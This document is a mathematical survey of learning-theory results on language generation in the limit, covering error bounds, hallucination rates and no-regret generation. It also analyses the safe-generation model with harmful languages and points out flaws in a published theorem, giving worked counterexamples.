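| 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | yes |

The doubling changes the learner's output in round 2. Three languages are still consistent, and no unrevealed number belongs to all of them. The numbers 1, 3 and 4 each belong to two. Since L₄ now has weight 2, the languages containing 4 have the largest total weight. If the learner only counted consistent languages, the count would be tied and it would output 1 again. It would do the same in round 3, making three errors in total, while the weighted learner makes one.

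Some collections force the full log₂ N errors. With four languages, let L₁ and L₂ share only the number 1, L₃ and L₄ share only the number 2, and every other number belong to at most one language. The learner's first output is missing from both languages of at least one pair, and the adversary reveals the number that this pair shares. The two languages then have no unrevealed number in common, so the learner's next output is missing from at least one of them, and the adversary makes that one the target. Kleinberg and colleagues extend this to any N with a binary tree of languages.

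The weighted learner also stops making errors as early as any learner can guarantee. Every consistent language has a positive weight, so a string has the whole total behind it only if it belongs to all of them. The learner therefore outputs an unseen string from the closure whenever there is one. It makes no errors after it has seen more distinct examples than the closure dimension C, which means that its errors number at most C + 1 as well as at most log₂ N. (Kleinberg and colleagues write C, leaving out the extra error that can occur because the learner moves first. Two languages with nothing in common have C = 0, and the first output can still be wrong.)

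### Infinite lists and the cost of speed

If the list is infinite, equal starting weights would add up to infinity. Kleinberg and colleagues instead give the i-th language a starting weight of 1/i² and let the learner consider only the first 2ᵗ languages in round t. The starting weights add up to π²/6, about 1.64, and by the same argument the total weight never exceeds this. The learner may err in every round before it considers the target Lᵢ, which is fewer than log₂ i rounds if i is greater than 1. After that, the weight of Lᵢ can double at most 2 log₂ i + 0.72 times. The learner therefore makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 errors, or 60 errors if the target is the millionth language on the list.

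This requires more than a membership oracle. To find the string with the most weight, the learner has to know whether certain intersections of languages contain any unrevealed string, and no finite number of membership queries can show that they contain none.

The bound does not limit when the errors occur. Charikar and Pabbaraju's non-uniform generator does have such a limit, making its last error on Lᵢ no later than about the larger of i and m(Lᵢ), where m(Lᵢ) is the size of the largest finite intersection of Lᵢ with any group of earlier languages. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a learner with this kind of guarantee must sometimes make at least i − 1 errors on Lᵢ.

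The proof arranges the universe of strings in infinitely many rows, each infinitely long, and fixes a large number n. L₁ is row 1. L₂ is the first n strings of row 1 and all of row 2. L₃ is the first n strings of row 1, the first n² of row 2 and all of row 3, and so on.

The adversary begins with the first n strings of row 1. If the target is L₁, the learner is guaranteed to have stopped making errors long ago, because L₁ has no earlier languages and m(L₁) is 0. So the learner must now output another string of L₁, which none of the later languages contain. The adversary then presents the first n² strings of row 2, after which the learner must, for the same reason, output a string that belongs only to L₂. By the time the adversary reaches row i, the learner has produced i − 1 strings that are not in Lᵢ.

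A slightly modified version of Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm still makes its last error early and makes at most 2(i − 1) errors in total, so the number of errors needed to achieve this speed grows linearly with i. For the millionth language in the collection just described, the fast learner makes at least 999,999 errors, while the weighted learner makes at most 60.

### Errors that never stop

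In the results so far, the learner eventually stops making errors. This is reasonable to demand when the collection is countable, since every countable collection allows generation in the limit. Some uncountable collections do not, and for these Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) ask in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* how often the learner has to be wrong.

A learner has hallucination rate β if, for every target and every enumeration, the fraction of wrong outputs in the first t rounds eventually stays below any number greater than β as t grows. The learner again responds after seeing an example. The adversary may not repeat strings, because it could otherwise raise the rate by withholding new information.

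A rate of 0 still allows infinitely many errors, and there is a collection of languages for which they are necessary. It is built from an infinite binary tree. The root holds one string, each of its two children holds two, each grandchild holds three, and so on, with no string appearing twice. Each infinite path down from the root defines a language, made up of all the strings on that path.

Once the adversary reveals one string from a node, the learner can infer that the target contains the node's other strings, and it outputs one that is still unrevealed if any remain. It can therefore err only when the adversary reveals a node's last string. Any k nodes on a path hold at least 1 + 2 + … + k strings, so the adversary needs at least k(k + 1)/2 rounds to reveal every string in k nodes. In a million rounds it can do this for at most 1,413 nodes, which limits the error rate to about 0.14%.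 After t rounds, the learner can have made at most about √(2t) errors, so the error rate tends to 0.

But no learner can stop making errors. The adversary reveals all the strings of the root, then all the strings of one child, and continues down the tree. When it finishes a node, the learner has to output a string from elsewhere. At most one of the two branches below contains that string, so the adversary takes one that doesn't. The learner therefore makes an error at every level.

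Panigrahi and colleagues then prove that for every β above 0 and up to 1, some collection allows a rate of β but no lower rate. For a rate of one half, let each node of a tree hold two strings and have three children. When the adversary reveals one string of a node, the learner can output the other if it is still unrevealed, so it errs in at most half of the rounds. The adversary can force errors in half of the rounds by revealing both strings of a node and then moving to a child whose branch contains neither of the learner's last two outputs, which makes the output after the second string always wrong.

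In the most extreme case, the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, allowing more errors doesn't help. The adversary can always reveal a number larger than every number it or the learner has produced so far. The revealed numbers form an infinite set, so they are a valid target, and the learner never outputs a correct unseen string.

A learner can have a low hallucination rate even when half of its distinct strings are invalid, because it may repeat a valid string that the adversary has not revealed. Suppose it outputs one valid string 99 times, then an invalid string once, and repeats this pattern with new strings each time. Its hallucination rate is 1%, but half of its distinct strings are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study learners that are not allowed to repeat strings, and again find a collection for every rate.

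### Guarantees after a fixed number of rounds

Even if a learner's errors eventually stop, there may be no guarantee about its output at any particular time. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) illustrates this with the collection of all languages that omit only finitely many positive integers. The collection is countable, and generation in the limit is easy because a learner that outputs larger and larger numbers eventually passes the last omitted one. But that number can be arbitrarily large.

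Against any learner, the adversary can reveal only numbers that the learner has not output. After any number of rounds T, the set of all positive integers except the learner's outputs is a language in the collection, and it contains every example. If this is the target, the learner has made T errors in T rounds. This holds for every T, so waiting longer does not help.

The bound of order log i still holds for this collection. It allows 300 errors in 300 rounds only if the target comes after position 2^99 on the list. A user who does not know the target's position therefore cannot calculate a limit on the number of errors from this bound.

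The difficulty arises because a language may omit arbitrarily many numbers. If each language omits at most k, a learner that never repeats an output makes at most k errors in total. For k = 1, this covers the languages N∖{i}. A learner that must never err abstains forever on these languages, but allowing one error, at an unpredictable time, is enough to avoid this.

Li and colleagues measure a learner by the most errors it can make in T rounds, over all candidate languages and all sequences of T distinct examples from them. They call a learner no-regret if this number grows more slowly than T. Its error rate after T rounds then has an upper bound that depends only on T and tends to 0 as T grows.

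No-regret generation is sometimes possible when generation in the limit is not. One example divides the universe into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … strings and includes every language that omits at most one string from each block. A learner that knows the number of rounds, T, in advance can choose a block with at least 2T strings, output a different one each time, and make at most one error. If it does not know T, it can move to a new and much larger block in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, which gives at most seven errors in the first million rounds. However, the errors never stop, because the adversary can make the learner's first output in each new block the omitted string. Since each block is finite, the learner must eventually either repeat a wrong string or move to another block and make a new error there.

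If we keep only the languages in this collection that omit finitely many strings in total, one error is enough for every fixed T, but no single learner has a finite limit on its errors over the whole game. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary online prediction, where the learner says whether a given string belongs to the target and is then told the answer, does not have this gap. In that setting, a limit that holds for every T also holds for the whole game.

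They also give an exact formula for the best possible worst-case number of errors. For each T, the fewest errors that a learner designed for that T can guarantee equals the most that an adversary can force if it sees each output before choosing its example and names the target only after round T. No-regret generation is possible exactly when this number grows more slowly than T. Given any upper bound on these numbers that grows without limit, a single learner that does not know T can keep its errors within four times that bound at every T. A version in which the adversary chooses when to stop gives the smallest possible bound on the total number of errors, which Kleinberg and colleagues had left open. These formulas are defined on a game tree and may be hard to compute for a given collection.

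The smallest worst-case number of errors over T rounds can grow in almost any way, depending on the collection of languages. Li and colleagues construct collections for which it grows like log T, √T or T/log T, up to constant factors. A simpler upper bound uses the Littlestone dimension, d, which is the largest number of errors an adversary can force in online prediction. If d is finite, a generator can keep its errors to the order of d log(1 + T/d), even without being told whether any string is valid. For every d ≥ 2, some collection requires errors of that order.

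These results assume that every example belongs to the target language. To allow for false examples, Kleinberg and colleagues reduce the weight of a candidate language when an example contradicts it, instead of setting the weight to 0. One version of their learner makes at most 2(M + log₂ N) errors, where N is the number of candidates and M is the number of false examples. False examples can do far more harm when the collection of candidates is infinite. Li and colleagues describe an infinite collection for which a learner makes at most two errors if all the examples are true. If false examples are allowed, the adversary can arrange, for any T, that some candidate excludes at least T/3 more of the learner's first T outputs than of the first T examples.

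### What a user could rely on

Suppose a user takes T outputs from a learner and cannot check them. The guarantees differ in what the user can conclude about these outputs without knowing the target language.

| Guarantee | Errors among the first T outputs | When the errors end |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, with abstention | none | there are none |
| Uniform generation | none after a known number of distinct examples | at that known point |
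| A fixed limit B on all errors | at most B | at an unknown time |
| No-regret generation | at most a known number, small compared with T if T is large | possibly never |
| Generation in the limit | possibly all T | at an unknown time |
| Hallucination rate 0 | possibly all T | possibly never |

The order of the rows is only partly a ranking. Li and colleagues prove that neither no-regret generation nor generation in the limit implies the other. The languages with finitely many omissions allow only generation in the limit, and the blocks with one omission each allow only no-regret generation. The no-regret guarantee is better for someone who will use the learner for a limited time, while generation in the limit is better for someone who can tolerate any number of early errors but needs them to stop.

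For a collection of a million languages, the weighted learner makes at most 19 errors, whether the user takes 10,000 outputs or ten million. An output picked at random from the 10,000 has at most a 0.19% chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable when an invalid string is a nuisance, but much less so when a single one does serious harm, because the learner cannot identify its wrong outputs or count the errors it has made. A long run of correct outputs is no reassurance about the next one either, since with Eₘ and Oₘ the learner is right a million times before its only error.

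## Identifying the safe part of a language

So far, an output could be wrong only by lying outside the target language K. In the model of Anastasopoulos and colleagues, some strings in K may be harmful, and the learner has to avoid those too. If K is fluent English, for example, it contains working instructions for making a poison, and a learner that generated perfectly from K might produce them.

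The adversary now picks two languages, K from one countable list and a harmful language H from another. The learner knows both lists, and every language on them is infinite. In each round, the adversary reveals a string, labeled 1 as a member of K or 0 as a member of H. It must eventually reveal every string of K with label 1 and every string of H with label 0. A string in both languages therefore gets both labels, in either order and possibly many rounds apart. The safe language K∖H is the set of strings in K but not in H.

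| Where the string lies | Labels it eventually gets | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| In K only | 1 | yes |
| In both K and H | 1 and 0 | no |
| In H only | 0 | no |
| In neither | none | no |

A string that has appeared with label 0 is harmful, whatever the adversary reveals later. A string that has appeared only with label 1 is in K, but the adversary may still reveal it with label 0 in any later round, so the learner may never be sure that a string it has seen is safe.

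### What the learner has to name

Anastasopoulos and colleagues first ask whether a learner can identify the safe language. In each round of safe identification, the learner names a language by its position on the list of candidates for K. It succeeds if, from some round on, it always names K∖H.

This definition requires correctness only in the limit, so a learner can satisfy it and still name languages full of harmful strings for the first million rounds.

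K∖H might not be one of the candidates for K, and then the learner couldn't name it. The definition therefore adds K∖H to the list at a random position. Taken literally, this can reveal the answer. If the set of all integers is the only candidate for K, the list then has two languages, and the learner can name the one that isn't the set of all integers. The impossibility proof avoids this by using a list that contains every possible safe language from the start, so nothing has to be added.

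### Why harmful examples might help

The strings with label 0 are negative examples for the safe language, and negative examples can make identification much easier. Gold also studied a learner that eventually sees every string in the universe, each correctly labeled as in or out of the target language. He called a sequence of such labeled strings an informant. With an informant, a learner can identify every countable collection of languages. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this theorem and studies learners that see only pairs of strings whose labels differ but are hidden.

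In the proof, the learner names in each round the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every language listed before the target's first appearance differs from it on at least one string. The informant must eventually include that string, and the learner then rules out that language for good. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner eventually names the target and never changes its answer.

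For example, if the collection consists of N and the languages Eₘ, an informant for E₁ eventually shows that 3 is not in the target. This rules out N, which no positive example could do.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that harmful examples do not in general make safe identification possible. They considered it plausible that such examples would, because the examples resemble a partial informant for K∖H.

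### A harmful language that keeps growing

The universe in their proof is the set of all integers, written Z here. The candidates for the harmful language form a growing chain:

- H₀ = {0, 2, 4, 6, …}
- H₁ = {−1, 0, 2, 4, 6, …}
- H₂ = {−2, −1, 0, 2, 4, 6, …}

In general, Hₐ contains the nonnegative even numbers and the negative integers from −1 down to −a. One more candidate, H∞, contains the same even numbers and all the negative integers.

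The adversary always chooses K = Z. If the harmful language is Hₐ, the safe language Z∖Hₐ consists of the positive odd numbers and all the integers below −a. If it is H∞, only the positive odd numbers are safe. The list of candidates for K consists of Z and all these safe languages.

The adversary works from a fixed sequence that alternates between two streams. The first stream lists every integer with label 1, in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The second lists 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on with label 0, and these numbers belong to every candidate for H. The sequence therefore begins 0 (label 1), 0 (label 0), 1 (label 1), 2 (label 0), −1 (label 1), 4 (label 0).

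In the first phase, the adversary plays this sequence as if the harmful language were H₀. If this phase continued forever, the examples would be a complete presentation of K = Z and H = H₀, so a successful learner must eventually name Z∖H₀. If the learner never does, the adversary stays in this phase and the learner fails. Once the learner names Z∖H₀, the adversary reveals −1 with label 0, which rules out H₀ as the harmful language.

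In the second phase, the adversary continues the sequence as if the harmful language were H₁. The correct answer would then be Z∖H₁, which contains −2, −3, −4 and so on, together with the positive odd numbers. If the learner never names this set, the adversary again stays in the phase forever. Once the learner names it, the adversary reveals −2 with label 0.

The third phase repeats this with H₂. The learner must eventually name Z∖H₂, which contains −3, −4, −5 and so on, together with the positive odd numbers. The adversary then reveals −3 with label 0 and moves on to H₃.

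If the phases never end, the adversary reveals every integer with label 1, and it reveals the nonnegative even numbers and the negative integers with label 0. This is a complete presentation of K = Z and H = H∞, whose safe language is the set of positive odd numbers. But the learner has named Z∖H₀, Z∖H₁, Z∖H₂ and so on, all of which are wrong, so it has made infinitely many errors and fails in this case too.

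Consider a learner that names Z∖Hₐ for the smallest a that fits the labels so far. Against this learner, the phases are as short as they can be:

| Round | Adversary reveals | Label | Learner names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Z∖H₀ |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | Z∖H₁ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Z∖H₁ |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | Z∖H₂ |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Z∖H₂ |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | Z∖H₃ |

A more cautious learner might always name the positive odd numbers. The adversary then never leaves the first phase, and the harmful language is H₀. The learner is wrong because every negative integer is safe, but no example will ever contradict its answer. The adversary reveals −1 with label 1, but it would also do so if −1 were harmful.

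The theorem, as Anastasopoulos and colleagues state it, allows the two lists to depend on the learner. Their proof shows the stronger result that every learner fails on the same two lists, with only the choice of H and the order of the examples changing from learner to learner.

### Which examples are missing

Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to missing negative examples. A string in neither K nor H never appears, so the learner may see only some of the strings outside the safe language. They conclude that a subset of the negative examples does not increase what a learner can infer.

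This explanation does not fit their own construction. Since K is Z, every integer outside K∖H belongs to H, and the adversary eventually reveals it with label 0. The learner therefore sees every negative example that an informant would provide.

The learner has no examples that are confirmed to be safe. An informant would label the integer −1 as a member of the safe language only if it were safe, but here every integer gets label 1, including the harmful ones. In the first round, the adversary reveals 0 with label 1. Z is the only candidate for K that contains 0, so the learner then knows K, and further examples with label 1 add no information. It still has to find out what H is, and its only evidence is a growing list of strings from H.

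Safe identification in this construction is therefore equivalent to identifying H from positive examples. Given a learner for safe identification, we can identify H from an enumeration of its strings. We label each string 0, insert all the integers with label 1 in between, and give the learner this sequence. Whenever it outputs Z∖Hₐ, we answer Hₐ, and whenever it outputs the positive odd numbers, we answer H∞. Conversely, a learner that can identify H can output its complement.

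But no learner can identify H from positive examples here. Any finite set of strings from H∞ is also contained in some Hₐ, so H∞ has no tell-tale. The phases above are Gold's growing-language argument with each harmful language replaced by its complement.

Shinohara (1985), in *Inductive Inference from Negative Data*, studied learners that see only strings outside their target, which amounts to inferring the target's complement from positive examples. Shinohara found that a collection can be learnable from positive examples but not from negative ones. The safe languages in this construction are such a collection. A learner given only an unlabeled list of safe strings could identify the safe language. It would name the positive odd numbers until a negative integer appeared, and from then on it would name Z∖H₍b₋₁₎, where −b is the negative integer closest to 0 that it has seen. This guess becomes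 correct as soon as the adversary reveals the safe negative integer closest to 0.

Harmful examples can also make identification possible when safe ones do not. Suppose the learner knows that K is N, the set of positive integers. The harmful language contains all the negative integers, and it may also contain every odd number above some odd m. The safe language is then either N or Eₘ, and no learner can identify this collection from safe strings alone. With harmful examples, the learner can name N until a positive number appears with label 0, and then name Eₘ, where m + 2 is the smallest such number so far. Once the adversary has revealed the smallest harmful positive number, the guess is correct from then on.

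The explanation that Anastasopoulos and colleagues give does apply when the learner does not know K. Suppose K is either N or one of the languages Eₘ, and H is always the set of negative integers. No string of K is harmful, so K∖H is K, and the learner gets no information about K from the strings with label 0. If K is E₁, the number 3 never appears with either label, and the learner can't rule out N. The task is then ordinary identification from positive examples, which is impossible for this collection by Gold's argument. This example also gives a simpler proof that safe identification is impossible in general.

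A string outside both languages is a problem only in this second situation. If the learner knows K, it knows that every string outside K is unsafe, and every unsafe string inside K eventually appears with label 0.

### When safe identification is possible

The impossibility theorem applies to particular pairs of lists. Safe identification is possible for other pairs, including any for which a learner could identify K from strings in K alone and H from strings in H alone. The learner guesses K from the strings labeled 1 and H from the strings labeled 0. After finitely many rounds, both guesses are correct and stop changing.

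The learner then has to find K∖H on the list, which it can do with membership oracles for the two lists. In round t, it computes the difference between its two current guesses on the first t strings of the universe and names the first language on the list that matches it on those strings. Once both guesses are right, any other language listed before K∖H differs from it on some string, and the learner rejects that language when t reaches that string's position.

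In the theorem's construction, the list for K meets this requirement and the list for H does not. The learner identifies K in the first round but cannot identify H. In the simpler example with N and the languages Eₘ, the learner knows H from the start but cannot identify K.

The requirement is not necessary, though. Suppose again that the candidates for K are N and the languages Eₘ, but that H is always the set of positive odd numbers. The learner still cannot identify K, but it doesn't need to. The candidates differ only in odd numbers, all of which are harmful, so the safe language is always the set of positive even numbers.

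An exact condition follows from treating each string and its label as a single item. The pair (K, H) then becomes one language of labeled strings, which the adversary enumerates. The game has no negative examples, because a string with label 0 is also a member of this combined language. Angluin's theorem carries over with a small change, though not word for word, as Anastasopoulos and colleagues warn, because the learner in their model has to name only K∖H and not the whole pair.

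The changed condition requires every pair (K, H) to have a finite set T of its labeled examples such that K′∖H′ = K∖H for every candidate pair (K′, H′) that also contains the examples in T and has K′ ⊆ K and H′ ⊆ H. Safe identification is possible exactly when this condition holds, assuming the learner knows both lists completely and has unlimited computing power.

Both halves of the proof adapt the earlier ones for tell-tales. If every pair has such a set, the learner searches a list of candidate pairs just as it searched a list of languages, and names the safe language of the pair it finds. If a pair stays consistent forever, its two languages contain K and H. If the learner also sees all of that pair's set T, the condition guarantees that the pair's safe language is K∖H. The learner may therefore settle on the wrong pair and still name the right safe language.

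For the converse, let T be a finite set of labeled examples from (K, H) after which a successful learner always names K∖H. If a smaller pair (K′, H′) also contains T, the learner still names K∖H when the adversary enumerates (K′, H′) instead. Since the learner is successful, K′∖H′ must equal K∖H.

The pair Z and H∞ fails the condition. Any finite set of its labeled examples is also consistent with the pair Z and Hₐ for some a, but the safe language of Z and Hₐ includes negative integers.

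No learner can identify the safe language in this construction, but generating from it is easy. Every candidate for K contains all the positive odd numbers, and no candidate for H contains any of them, so a learner that always outputs the smallest positive odd number it has not seen is safe in every round. The guesses that no example can refute are too small here, so every string they contain is safe to output, whereas in ordinary identification they are too large, and a learner that generates from them may produce invalid strings.

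## Generating safe strings when the harmful language is also unknown

In the last construction, the positive odd numbers were safe for every pair of candidates, but other lists may have no such strings. A learner can generate valid strings from every countable collection, but Anastasopoulos and colleagues correctly conclude that it can't generate safe strings for every pair of countable lists. However, their main theorem, that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, fails for some collections and needs extra conditions.

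### Two definitions of safe generation

The adversary again reveals strings of K with label 1 and strings of H with label 0. In each round, the learner now outputs a string or the symbol ⊥. What counts as success depends on how many safe strings there are:

- If K∖H is infinite, then from some round on, every output must be a string of K∖H that the adversary has not yet revealed.
- If K∖H is finite or empty, then from some round on, every output must be ⊥.

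We call this strict safe generation. In the section on learners that must never be wrong, outputting ⊥ meant only that the learner declined to answer and was never an error, but here it amounts to claiming that the set of safe strings, K∖H, is finite. That claim is wrong if K∖H is infinite. A learner that always outputs ⊥ never produces a harmful string, but it fails on every pair with infinitely many safe strings.

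The learner must output ⊥ even if safe strings exist but there are only finitely many, because it would eventually run out of new ones. If K is N, the set of positive integers, and H is N∖{7}, then 7 is safe, but the learner must still output ⊥ in the limit. Anastasopoulos and colleagues include this requirement because they consider it unacceptable to output an unsafe string when no safe one is available.

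They also define a relaxed version that doesn't require the learner to output ⊥. The learner always outputs a string, and if K∖H is finite or empty, any string is allowed, including a harmful one. Replacing each ⊥ with an arbitrary string turns any learner that succeeds at the strict version into one that succeeds at the relaxed version. So if the relaxed version is impossible for some pair of lists, the strict version is impossible too.

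### Why the critical-language algorithm fails

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm fails if it is run on a list of every possible safe language, with the strings labeled 1 as examples. The algorithm rejects a language as soon as some example lies outside it. A string labeled 1 may later prove harmful and so lie outside the correct safe language, in which case the algorithm can reject that language.

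For example, suppose the learner knows that K is N, and that H is either the positive even numbers or the negative integers. The safe language is then either the positive odd numbers or all of N. Suppose H is in fact the positive even numbers. When the adversary reveals 2 with label 1, the algorithm rejects the positive odd numbers, which are the correct safe language. When the adversary later reveals 2 with label 0, the algorithm also rejects N. It then has no candidates left and its output is arbitrary, although any positive odd number would have been safe in either case.

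Treating a string as an example only while it has label 1 and not label 0 does not fix this. The odd numbers would become consistent again once 2 had both labels, but the adversary can reveal 2 and 4 with label 1, then 2 with label 0, then 6 with label 1, then 4 with label 0, and so on, with the odd numbers mixed in. Some even number then always has label 1 but not yet label 0, so the correct safe language looks inconsistent in every round, even though each harmful number eventually gets its second label. The original proof no longer works, because it depends on the target being consistent throughout.

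Another plan is to generate from K alone and skip any string that has appeared with label 0. If K is N and H is the even numbers, a learner that outputs the smallest number it has not seen can output harmful strings forever. The adversary reveals 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and so on with label 1, and shows each even number again later with label 0, so the smallest unseen number is always even. Rejecting every candidate for K that contains a harmful string does not help either, since the true K may contain harmful strings.

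We could also run the algorithm on pairs of candidates, treating each string and its label as one item, as in the condition for safe identification. The true pair (K, H) then always stays consistent. From some round on, the algorithm picks a pair (K′, H′) with K′ inside K and H′ inside H. Every string of K′ is therefore valid, but choosing one outside H′ doesn't guarantee safety, because it may still lie in H.

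### Building an identifier from a safe generator

Theorem 5.1 of Anastasopoulos and colleagues states that safe generation is at least as hard as ordinary identification. Their proof starts from a hypothetical safe generator and uses it to build a learner that identifies the target in a collection L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. This learner, the identifier, sees only positive examples from one target language K. In round t it does the following:

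1. It takes the first t languages on the list and drops those that are inconsistent with the examples.
2. It sorts the remaining languages so that a language always comes before any larger language that contains it.
3. It names the language that comes first in the sorted list.

The identifier needs the safe generator for the sorting because a membership oracle alone can't determine whether Lᵢ lies inside Lⱼ. To compare the two languages, the identifier sets up a safe generation problem. It gives the generator t strings from Lᵢ labeled 1 and t strings from Lⱼ labeled 0, then asks the oracle whether the generator's output is in Lᵢ but not in Lⱼ. If so, Lᵢ cannot lie inside Lⱼ. The identifier can also swap the two languages and repeat the test.

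| Relation between the languages | Does the test find a string in Lᵢ∖Lⱼ? | Does the test find a string in Lⱼ∖Lᵢ? |
|---|---|---|
| Lᵢ lies properly inside Lⱼ | no | yes |
| Lⱼ lies properly inside Lᵢ | yes | no |
| They are equal | no | no |
| Neither contains the other | yes | yes |

A "yes" is conclusive because the oracle has confirmed a string in the difference. A "no" may be wrong, since the generator is reliable only in the limit and may still be making errors on this pair of languages. The table also applies only if every nonempty difference is infinite. If Lᵢ∖Lⱼ contains only a few strings, even a perfect generator does not have to find one. Anastasopoulos and colleagues exclude finite differences from this proof's setup in a footnote, although their definition of safe generation covers them.

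The relaxed version is enough for the tests. If Lᵢ is a subset of Lⱼ, the generator may output any string, but no string passes the oracle's check because Lᵢ∖Lⱼ is empty. Anastasopoulos and colleagues give the proof for the relaxed version and describe the extension to the strict version as straightforward.

No example can refute a language that properly contains K, so the sorting is meant to place these languages after K. The examples eventually refute each language that does not contain K, and once all of those are gone, K should come first.

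### The last step of the proof

The last step of the proof requires a round by which the generator has permanently stopped making errors on every pair of languages, and the examples have ruled out every language that could come before K without containing it. Anastasopoulos and colleagues take this round to be the maximum of the times at which the individual events happen. This maximum exists when the list is finite, but an infinite list may give infinitely many times that grow without limit, so there may be no maximum.

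A weaker assumption about the generator is enough. A language that contains K and appears after K on the original list can never move ahead of K in the sorting, because the identifier would need to find a string of K that the larger language lacks. So the only larger languages that the generator must help to move behind K are those listed before it. There are finitely many of these, so the times needed to test them have a maximum.

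The proof fails at its assumption about the examples. Let Fₘ be the set of positive integers not divisible by 2ᵐ, so F₁ contains the odd numbers and F₂ the numbers not divisible by 4. Each of these languages is a proper subset of the next, and all are proper subsets of N. Let N, F₁, F₂, F₃, … be the list for both K and H.

A relaxed safe generator exists for this collection. A number's exponent is the number of times 2 divides it, so 12 has exponent 2, and Fₘ contains exactly the numbers with exponent below m. The generator finds the largest exponent seen with label 0 and outputs an unseen number whose exponent is one higher. If H is Fₘ, the adversary must eventually reveal a number with exponent m − 1 and label 0. From then on, every output has exponent m, so it lies outside H and belongs to any K larger than H. If K is not larger than H, there are no safe strings, and the relaxed version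 allows any output.

This collection also has no nonempty finite differences, so the footnote does not exclude it. We can therefore run the identifier with a generator that meets every requirement. Suppose the target is N and the adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on:

| Round | Adversary reveals | Consistent languages among the first t | Language named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | N | N |
| 2 | 2 | N | N |
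| 3 | 3 | N, F₂ | F₂ |
| 4 | 4 | N, F₃ | F₃ |
| 5 | 5 | N, F₃, F₄ | F₃ |
| 8 | 8 | N, F₄, F₅, F₆, F₇ | F₄ |
| 16 | 16 | N, F₅ up to F₁₅ | F₅ |

The identifier never names N after round 2. The adversary refutes each Fₘ by revealing 2ᵐ, but by then the larger Fₘ₊₁ is available to replace it, so some Fₘ remains unrefuted at every round.

The language named in each row is the smallest consistent one, so the failure isn't due to errors in the sorting. No other identifier would do better, because every finite set of positive integers fits inside some Fₘ, so N has no tell-tale and the collection is not identifiable. The relaxed version of Theorem 5.1 is therefore false for this collection.

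There is a more general reason why this type of proof can't work. Whether one candidate lies inside another depends only on the list, so a learner with unlimited computing power could already work it out. Gold's argument shows that even such a learner cannot identify some collections. A safe generator used only to compare candidates gives this learner no information about which is the target.

The mistaken step resembles swapping the order of "for every" and "there exists". Every language that might come before K disappears in some round, but there may be no single round by which they have all disappeared. Translating a proof into a formal language makes such steps easier to catch. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a library that covers results from 30 papers on language generation in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In the library's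 formal definition of generation in the limit, the target and its enumeration are fixed before the time after which the outputs are correct, so that time may depend on both.

Li and Zhang also found other errors in this literature. For instance, two languages with no strings in common contradict an intermediate claim in a published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju. A short repair fixed the proof without changing the algorithm, so the theorem still holds. Li and Zhang also classify 14 of the 405 claims in their records as inconsistent or contradicted as currently stated. They do not cite *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, so the library probably does not include Theorem 5.1. Kleinberg and colleagues do describe safe generation as a variant of the original model, in one sentence of their review of related work.

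### A collection on which ⊥ is always right

Restoring the duty to output ⊥ is not enough to rescue the theorem. Take again the collection made up of N and every language N∖{i}, and use it as the list for both K and H. Any two of these languages differ in at most two numbers. For any choice of K and H, the safe language therefore has at most one string:

| K | H | K∖H |
|---|---|---|
| N | N | empty |
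| N | N∖{i} | {i} |
| N∖{i} | N | empty |
| N∖{i} | N∖{j}, with j different from i | {j} |
| N∖{i} | N∖{i} | empty |

The right answer is ⊥ in every case, so a learner that ignores its examples and always outputs ⊥ achieves strict safe generation from the first round.

But no learner can identify this collection. For any finite set T of positive integers, there is a number i outside T, so N∖{i} contains T and is a proper subset of N. N therefore has no tell-tale. If the identifier from Theorem 5.1 used the generator that always outputs ⊥, every test would return "no", and every pair of languages would look equal. The identifier breaks such ties by the order of the original list, so if N came first and the target were N∖{1}, it would name N forever.

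So "at least as hard" is false if it means that any collection allowing safe generation also allows identification. But the claim may instead be about a single generator that works for all lists, since the safe generator in the paper's pseudocode takes the two lists as inputs. The theorem would then mean that if such a generator existed, some learner could identify every collection.

That statement is true only because no universal safe generator exists, as shown below, and an implication with a false premise is always true. We therefore can't use it to judge how hard safe generation is for any particular collection, or to replace a direct proof that a universal generator is impossible.

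### When safe generation does imply identification

The two counterexamples suggest two conditions for the theorem. The collection of N and the Fₘ allows safe generation only if the learner is not required to output ⊥. The collection of N and the N∖{i} allows it only because the differences are finite. The implication holds if we add the ⊥ requirement and rule out finite differences between nested languages.

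Suppose that whenever one language in a collection is a proper subset of another, the larger language has infinitely many strings that the smaller one lacks. If some learner achieves strict safe generation with this collection as the list for both K and H, then the collection satisfies Angluin's condition.

For the proof, let L be any language in the collection, and suppose the adversary picks L as both K and H. Every string of L is then harmful, so the learner must output ⊥ in every round from some round on. As in the proof that identification requires tell-tales, it follows that there is a finite sequence of labeled strings from L after which the learner keeps outputting ⊥, whatever further labeled strings of L it sees.

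Let T be the set of strings in that finite sequence. Suppose some candidate L′ contained T and was a proper subset of L. The adversary could then present the same sequence and continue with K = L and H = L′. This is allowed because L′ contains every string that has appeared with label 0. Since L′ is a subset of L, all the later examples would also be possible if H were L, so the learner would keep outputting ⊥. But L∖L′ is infinite, so the learner would have to output safe strings. This contradicts the assumption that the learner succeeds, so no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale for L.

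By Angluin's theorem, a learner that knows the whole list and has unlimited computing power can then identify the collection. Unlike the sorting procedure, this proof uses the generator's behavior to get information about the target's possible rivals. The examples shown by the round in which ⊥ becomes permanent form a finite set that no smaller candidate can contain.

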